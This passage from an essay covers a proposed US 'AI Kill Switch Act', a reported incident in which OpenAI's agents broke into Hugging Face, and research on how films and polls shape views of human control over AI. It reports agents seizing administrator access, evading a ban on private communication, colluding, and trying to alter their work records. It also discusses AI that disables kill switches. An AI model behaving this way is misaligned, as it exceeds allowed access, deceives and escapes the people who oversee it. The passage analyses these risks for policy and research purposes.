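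DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) raises the possibility that models will one day be able to bypass a kill switch, which is the doubt that matters most for the no-retry argument. The German broadcaster adds that the government would still rely on private companies to carry out its orders. Even if a law requires companies to have a working switch, it can't ensure that the switch would work against an AI that has prepared for it.

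The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and locked its controllers out of their own servers. It objects that "good science fiction makes for bad policy". That criticism applies more to the bill's name than to its contents, which are mostly about reports, records and partial restrictions. The scenario is also not entirely fictional, because OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of one of the company's research clusters.

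Other critics worry more about officials than about AI. Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab*, warns that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". The bill is narrower than that, since it requires an incident, consultation and a report to Congress, but a company would have to comply with an order before contesting it. If the department did not answer a request for reconsideration within five days, the request would count as refused. Existing law, however, already lets officials halt a model with fewer safeguards than the bill contains, as the Commerce Department showed in June.

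TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a continuity concern for businesses, because a company that relies on a model could lose it overnight. Foreign customers have more reason to worry than most after the June order. Zvi mentions that, a day before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, Secretary of State Marco Rubio was reportedly telling American diplomats to play down talk of a "tech kill switch".

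At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had elected caucus chair on November 18, wanted Congress to pass the bill before the congressional term ended in early January. If Congress doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it.

### What the break-in says about second tries

Christiano and Marks, who expect people to learn from failures with weaker AIs, can fairly cite the break-in as an example. It did limited damage, and after OpenAI's first attempt to fix the problem failed, the company could still try again. It then paused some of its training to improve security, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI also let outside investigators read more than a thousand of the agents' records and publish what they found.

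OpenAI also learned things that would have been hard to work out in advance. The agents' persistence was dangerous mainly when a task was impossible, so the company now rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping. Giving models ChatGPT's instructions and software setup could reduce their tendency to attack computer systems during the test more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's monitoring of models' written reasoning would have caught the agents more than a day before they broke into Hugging Face, but the company hadn't been running it on these tests.

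The newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI. That describes the attack on Hugging Face quite well, since the agents ran into time limits and another company's defences. The newsletter also says that risks materialise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. The break-in is a clear counterexample, because a model that OpenAI never deployed carried out most of it.

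None of this tests the critical try. The agents got in each other's way, left readable notes about what they were doing and spent days trying to satisfy a check that didn't exist. They couldn't stop OpenAI from locking up the weights. A defender of the no-retry argument can accept every lesson OpenAI drew and still say that the lessons come from AIs that misbehaved while people could correct them. The argument is about an AI that waits to misbehave until people can't correct it, and such an AI might have left Hugging Face alone in July.

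The break-in is more informative about some of the safeguards people hope will hold before then. Carlsmith suggests preventing AIs from communicating privately so that they can't combine against people. OpenAI tried this, and its agents evaded the restriction twice. Kraus hopes that most AI agents would refuse to collude, but most of those in the break-in joined in. Nearly all were copies of one model, though, so a more varied population might behave differently.

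Marks's case for learning by trial and error depends on how well people use the time they have, and OpenAI's record here is mixed. It failed to act on the signs in May, stopped too soon in June and misunderstood the problem in early July. Its response matched the scale of the problem only after the agents had broken into another company.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, is more alarmed than OpenAI. Platformer quotes her as writing that the incident "feels like it’s more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Nobody has a way to measure this, and a system can have half the methods a takeover needs and no chance of completing one. Cotra said on the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra* episode that the incident "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get".

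She has good reason to fear that later warnings will be less clear. The agents tried to alter the records of their work, mostly without success. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to get through so many records, and they say they can't rule out that it misled them. A failure is fully survivable only if people can find out what happened, and that already depended partly on whether a model under investigation reported accurately.

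## What viewers and politicians take from these endings

The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cite a poll in which 86% of American voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. Those voters may have been influenced by almost sixty years of films in which somebody reaches the switch in time.

That would require films about hostile AI to affect both how people feel about AI and what they believe about human control over it. Their endings would also have to matter separately from all the killing that comes before. Most of the research is about feelings, and some is about control.

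### Feelings about AI

In March 2020, University of Delaware researchers surveyed about 1,900 American adults. Among those who frequently watched science fiction, 67% wanted more done to develop AI, compared with 55% of those who didn't watch it, according to *Artificial intelligence*, an article from the university's news service, UDaily. Paul Brewer, one of the researchers, called this fascinating because films so often show AI in a bad light. The Charles Koch Foundation funded the research.

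The figures show a correlation, which could exist even if no film changed anybody's mind. Suppose that 70% of people who already like technology favour developing AI, whatever they watch, and 40% of everybody else does. If nine in ten science fiction fans like technology, 67% of fans will favour developing AI (0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 40%). If only half of non-viewers like technology, 55% of them will. These invented numbers reproduce the real gap exactly.

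Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, looked for this kind of explanation in the same survey. After allowing for education, income, politics, reliance on technology and other differences, they found no clear link between watching science fiction and supporting AI. They interviewed 1,205 of the same people about six months later. Watching science fiction didn't predict whether someone's opinion of AI had risen or fallen, but following technology news did. The keenest followers had moved about a third of a point further in AI's favour, on a five-point scale, than people who rarely followed it.

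Science fiction did seem to matter in combination with other habits. Opinion moved further in AI's favour among heavy viewers who also followed technology news, and less far among those who often discussed technology with friends, family or colleagues. The researchers had suspected something like this, because news coverage at the time was mostly upbeat and might bring the friendlier robots to mind, whereas people in older focus groups on nuclear power and genetics had brought up films to illustrate the dangers. But the combinations explained less than 1% of the differences in people's later opinions.

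People who have seen more robot films also tend to think better of robots, according to *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them* (Riek, Adams and Robinson, 2011), a survey of 287 people. The number of films they had seen from a list of twelve explained about 8% of the differences in their attitudes. Seeing each of three films with likeable robots, including *Wall-E*, was associated with slightly warmer attitudes, while seeing *The Terminator* or *2001* had no measurable association. This is another correlation, and 132 of the participants filled in the questionnaire at a London event built around a screening of *Blade Runner*, which presumably attracted people who already liked robots.

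The pattern looks different for weapons, as viewers can evidently like the idea of AI and still oppose arming it. In a 2018 survey experiment on "killer robots", the political scientists Young and Carpenter found that Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed AIs were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Reminding people of such films before asking for their opinion strengthened the link among the heaviest viewers. The researchers chose at random who got the reminder, but not who had seen the films, so the link itself is a correlation.

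In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues tested how a film affects its viewers by randomly assigning 56 students to watch one of two films from 2012. One group saw *Robot and Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief befriends his care robot. The other saw a comedy about a man who says he has built a time machine.

The students who had watched the robot film had a much clearer idea of what a care robot could do, by a full point on a five-point scale, and almost all of that difference remained two weeks later. But on average they were no more willing to use one. The researchers suggest that understanding a robot better may make it more appealing in some ways and more off-putting in others. *Robot and Frank* ends with Frank wiping the robot's memory at the robot's own suggestion, but the questionnaire was about care for the elderly and included no questions about who should be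 able to switch off a robot.

Brewer and colleagues describe an experiment, led by Bingaman, in which participants saw pictures of either menacing AIs, such as Skynet and Ultron, or helpful robots. They also read a text that presented AI as either social progress or a Pandora's box. Support for AI was lowest among people who got the menacing pictures with the alarming text, and highest among those who got the helpful robots with the hopeful text. So images from these films can affect opinion, at least briefly, when an argument accompanies them. Films supply a plot as well as an argument, but participants saw only pictures and text, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a plot.

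### Beliefs about control

Surveys of attitudes toward AI can't show whether respondents expect people to stay in charge of it. Someone can dislike AI and still be quite sure that people will control it, or be fond of it and expect it to take over.

*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports a spring 2020 survey that gave 1,222 Americans a list of things AI might be able to do. Only 19% ticked "take over the world", while 51% ticked "replace human jobs". People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than the rest to believe AI could take over.

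Whether people found AI on screen realistic made more difference to their views than whether they relied on the films. Nader and colleagues report that those who found it realistic were 1.3 times as likely to think that AI could take over the world, or about 24% compared with 19% in the published counts. A gap that large between groups of those sizes would occur by chance about one time in five. The researchers report it as statistically significant, but their test may also have included undecided people. Those who found screen AI realistic were also much more optimistic about AI's future, which would be surprising if they had taken *The Terminator* as a forecast.

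Even if the link is real, it could run in either direction. Anyone who already thinks machines could take over will find a film about it more believable.

Interviews give a better idea of how people use the films when they think. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of whom studied science or technology. Half the interviews took place in 2021–22, before ChatGPT, and half in 2024–25. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, regardless of how likely either was, and asked separately what the student really expected.

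Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction unprompted. About a third used a film as shorthand and assumed the interviewer would know what they meant. When asked to describe a distant and terrible future, one said, "Like the Matrix!" Eight students said science fiction hadn't influenced them, but seven of them had already brought it up unprompted.

Two students considered science fiction highly realistic, six dismissed it entirely, and most of the rest thought it exaggerated something true. They tended to place the really bad outcomes 100 or 200 years away, though some thought a milder version of the same problem might come sooner.

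The students had much more trouble imagining a good future. Many offered smart homes and robots that do the washing-up, and only a few could name a hopeful film. Vicsek and Pinter call this an "imagination gap" and think it comes from a shortage of stories, because the students were willing to be hopeful but had few examples to draw on. The sample is small and young, and the researchers don't claim it represents anyone else.

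Their interviews also show why the films' influence is hard to measure. One person said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Others had picked up the idea of a machine takeover from jokes on the internet. There are also few non-viewers to compare with viewers. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. If almost everyone has absorbed the same story, a survey that compares fans with other people will miss most of the story's influence.

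### Does the ending matter?

None of these researchers compared people who saw the machine lose with people who saw it win. They counted films, showed pictures or asked about science fiction in general. *Colossus*, where the machine wins, and *Age of Ultron*, where it loses, each count as one film about a hostile AI.

The Budapest interviews offer slight evidence that viewers remember the threat better than the victory. One student described a world in flames, with people fleeing robots and perhaps living under a robot dictatorship, and thought the picture probably came from a film. Others named *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* as pictures of doom. In the *Terminator* series, though, people beat the machines in 2029, and the plot depends on it. If viewers remember the burning cities and forget the victory, the usual ending may reassure them less than its critics fear.

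It's only a hint, because the interviewers had just told students to imagine a very negative future, which gave them no reason to add that John Connor wins in the end.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could write a short story about a rogue AI with two different endings, give each reader one at random, and ask whether people would find a way to stop such a machine in real life. They could also show one group *Terminator 2* as released and another group the film with its discarded peaceful ending, so that the two versions would differ only in how sure viewers could be that the danger had passed.

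A study of film endings would need many more people than Appel and colleagues had. With 28 people in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about three-quarters of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's answers vary. The last few minutes of a film are unlikely to have that large an effect. A difference of a fifth of a standard deviation is more believable, and detecting it would take about 400 people in each group.

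### What voters said about an off switch

The 86% figure comes from *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's report on its online survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. Respondents read three statements about keeping control of AI and could agree, disagree or answer "not sure". The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording and the results by party.

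| Statement, slightly shortened | Agree | Disagree | Democrats who agree | Republicans who agree | Independents who agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems | 86% | 6% | 88% | 83% | 86% |
| There is a serious risk of losing control as AI grows more powerful, and Congress should ensure it is addressed | 84% | 7% | 87% | 82% | 82% |
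| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control | 82% | 8% | 84% | 83% | 79% |

Agreement on this scale across parties is rare in American politics. Support was lower among voters aged 18 to 34, but 74% of them still wanted the switch. The survey ended the day before the government's order to Anthropic and a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so neither event could have affected the answers.

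It is harder to say how much respondents want an off switch. In most of its other questions, the institute gave them an objection or an alternative to consider. When it asked about letting government experts test the most advanced models, for example, it mentioned that critics feared too much official influence and slower development, and 59% were in favour. It did not tell respondents that an off switch might cost money, cut off a service they use or give officials a new power.

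Answers in the institute's survey depended on the alternative offered. 57% of respondents preferred to ban data centres altogether when the alternative was a local data centre with no AI rules, but only 38% did when it was one with safety rules. An off switch would probably keep majority support under harder questioning, but not necessarily 86%.

The bill's sponsors claim slightly more than the survey shows. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu says it shows support for requiring "this exact kind of guaranteed shutdown capability", but respondents agreed only that there should be an off switch. AI Policy Institute acknowledges that the question named no mechanism, and explains that researchers use the term for several different things: control over the specialised chips an AI needs, the power to cut off or restrict access to a model, and physical control of a data centre's electricity and network.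 Respondents who agreed may have had any of these in mind, or simply a big red button.

It also matters who asked the questions. In the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026), a press release on an earlier survey, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the Kill Switch Act, calls the institute's results "our polling". This doesn't make the results wrong, but it makes it more important to read the survey questions, which the institute publishes.

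The other relevant poll has a similar background. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and whose national security lead endorsed the bill, published a survey of 2,000 American adults from the autumn of 2025. The polling firm, Bryson Gillette, tested what people knew about present-day AI. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that just under half correctly judged AI's ability to deceive people, and even fewer correctly judged its ability to act to avoid a shutdown.

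Together, the two polls suggest that many people want an off switch without knowing that the machine might interfere with it. The polls had different respondents and were eight months apart, so nobody can say how many people hold both positions. HAL, Colossus and Skynet all resist being switched off, so if films taught the public one fact about AI, it should be that a machine might do this. Perhaps people know this about Skynet but consider it fiction. The students in Budapest regularly separated films from reality in this way.

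### Three presidents and their films

Politicians watch films too, and sometimes there is a record of what they did next.

The best-documented case is Ronald Reagan, who saw *WarGames* at Camp David in June 1983. A few days later he asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether somebody could really break into the military's computers like that. Vessey looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computer systems. The title of MEL Magazine's oral history of *WarGames* credits the film with inspiring his cybersecurity policy.

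*WarGames* did influence policy, since the film prompted Reagan's question, which led to an investigation and then a directive. But Reagan asked about the teenager with the modem, and the directive was meant to keep intruders out of computers. It did nothing about machines that might ignore their operators. The ending also couldn't have taught Reagan to rely on an off switch, because nobody in the film manages to use one.

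Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* at Camp David in 2023. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. That October Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government.

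The evidence here is thinner. Reed was describing a mood, and he said Biden might already have been worried. The White House had announced in July, the month the film opened, that it was working on an order. The film may have added some urgency, but there is no sign that it added anything to the order's text.

*Dead Reckoning* is also only the first half of a story, and it ends with the Entity still at large and the heroes holding only a key. So Biden saw a rogue AI sink a submarine and remain undefeated, and by Reed's account he was more worried afterward. This is only one anecdote, but it is consistent with the idea that a story without a victory leaves people uneasy.

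Barack Obama's best-known remark on the subject is a joke he made in a 2016 interview with Wired. Discussing the chance that researchers might one day build an AI with general intelligence, he said that somebody just had to be close to the power cord and yank it out of the wall when that was about to happen. Earlier in the conversation, he had mentioned *The Matrix* as the sort of thing people hear about in science fiction.

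The joke resembles a shutdown victory, in which somebody sees the danger coming, there is one cord, and the machine doesn't stop them from pulling it. But the resemblance is the only evidence of a link to fiction. Obama didn't say he got the idea from a film, and anybody who has unplugged a crashed computer could have made the same joke. It would also be unfair to treat it as his policy on AI.

The Kill Switch Act's name also recalls film endings in which the heroes shut down the machine, and the press release says that OpenAI's model "went rogue", as people say of computers in films. But the release mentions no film and bases its case on real incidents.

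### Reassurance or demand

Some people worry that these endings teach false confidence. If the hero always finds the core in the last ten minutes, viewers may come to feel that a real rogue AI will also have a core and that someone will find it in time. Christopher McQuarrie wanted to give his audience "a release" from its anxiety, and viewers who feel that release might be less inclined to write to a member of Congress.

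The same endings can also teach people what to ask for. A viewer who has watched astronauts, generals and scientists look for a way to stop a machine may conclude that somebody should build an off switch before it is needed. On this reading, the films prepare people for a real emergency and have made the public enthusiastic about the idea.

The polls fit the second reading better, since the films don't seem to have made people complacent. People who expected a last-minute rescue would have little reason to care what companies do now, yet 82% told the AI Policy Institute that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% wanted superhuman AI held back until it was proven safe and controllable, or never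 built. Those respondents wanted prevention, which goes well beyond what most of the films recommend. In the same survey, Bryson Gillette found that half of Americans thought advanced AI very likely to do humanity significant harm if developers built it without proper safeguards, and half expected developers to build expert-level AI with minimal safeguards.

But neither poll connects people's answers to what they had watched. People might want an off switch because of *Terminator 2*, because of the news, or because ordinary machines like lawnmowers have one. Almost any adult would agree that there should be a way to stop a powerful machine, even if they had never seen a film about one. The polls suggest that the public isn't complacent, but they are hardly evidence that films made it vigilant.

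The same person can also take both lessons. Someone may insist on a switch and then stop worrying once the law requires one. That would be reasonable for a lawnmower, but for an AI able to disable the switch it would be false confidence again, this time reached by demanding a precaution. The word "guaranteed" in the institute's question makes this mistake easier, because it encourages people to approve of a promise that nobody yet knows how to keep for such an AI.

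Films might also affect *when* people would agree to use a switch. On screen, the moment is usually obvious because the crew are dead, the missiles are counting down, or the computer has announced that it is God. A viewer who has learned to expect that much warning might strongly support having a switch but object to turning off a popular product because of some odd messages on an internal server. A pollster could test this by asking how strong the evidence would have to be before people accepted a week without a service they depend on. The answers would be a better measure of complacency than another question about whether the switch should exist.

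### The complaint about present harms

Other critics object to takeover stories whether or not the hero wins, arguing that rogue machines draw attention away from what AI is already doing to people. Vicsek and Pinter think their interviews lend this some support. The students described uprisings and machine dictatorships in detail and placed them a century or two away, but before ChatGPT they had much less to say about biased algorithms, misinformation or lost jobs. Psychological research suggests people are less motivated to act on threats that seem remote. A public with this mix of stories could therefore do nothing to prevent a takeover and also overlook more immediate dangers.

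Obama similarly said in the Wired interview that he had told his national security team to worry less for now about machines taking over the world and more about hostile people using AI to break into systems.

The evidence that one fear crowds out the other is weak, though. In Nader and colleagues' survey, 532 people thought AI could surveil people and 624 thought it could replace jobs, each more than twice the number who believed in a takeover. Their focus groups had just watched clips from *Terminator 2*, *2001* and *Age of Ultron*, but still raised bias, privacy and surveillance more often than doomsday. The Budapest students of 2024–25, who had used ChatGPT and similar tools, talked more about misinformation, jobs and fairness than the earlier group did, although they still brought up the films. To prove the complaint, researchers would have to show that watching a takeover film makes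 people less concerned about, say, biased hiring software.

Vicsek and Pinter raise a different worry, that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film. This deserves at least as much attention. A few of their students had reacted against the gloom on screen by becoming more positive about AI. When the Washington Examiner made its jibe about science fiction and the Kill Switch Act, AI agents had already broken into a real company's computers.
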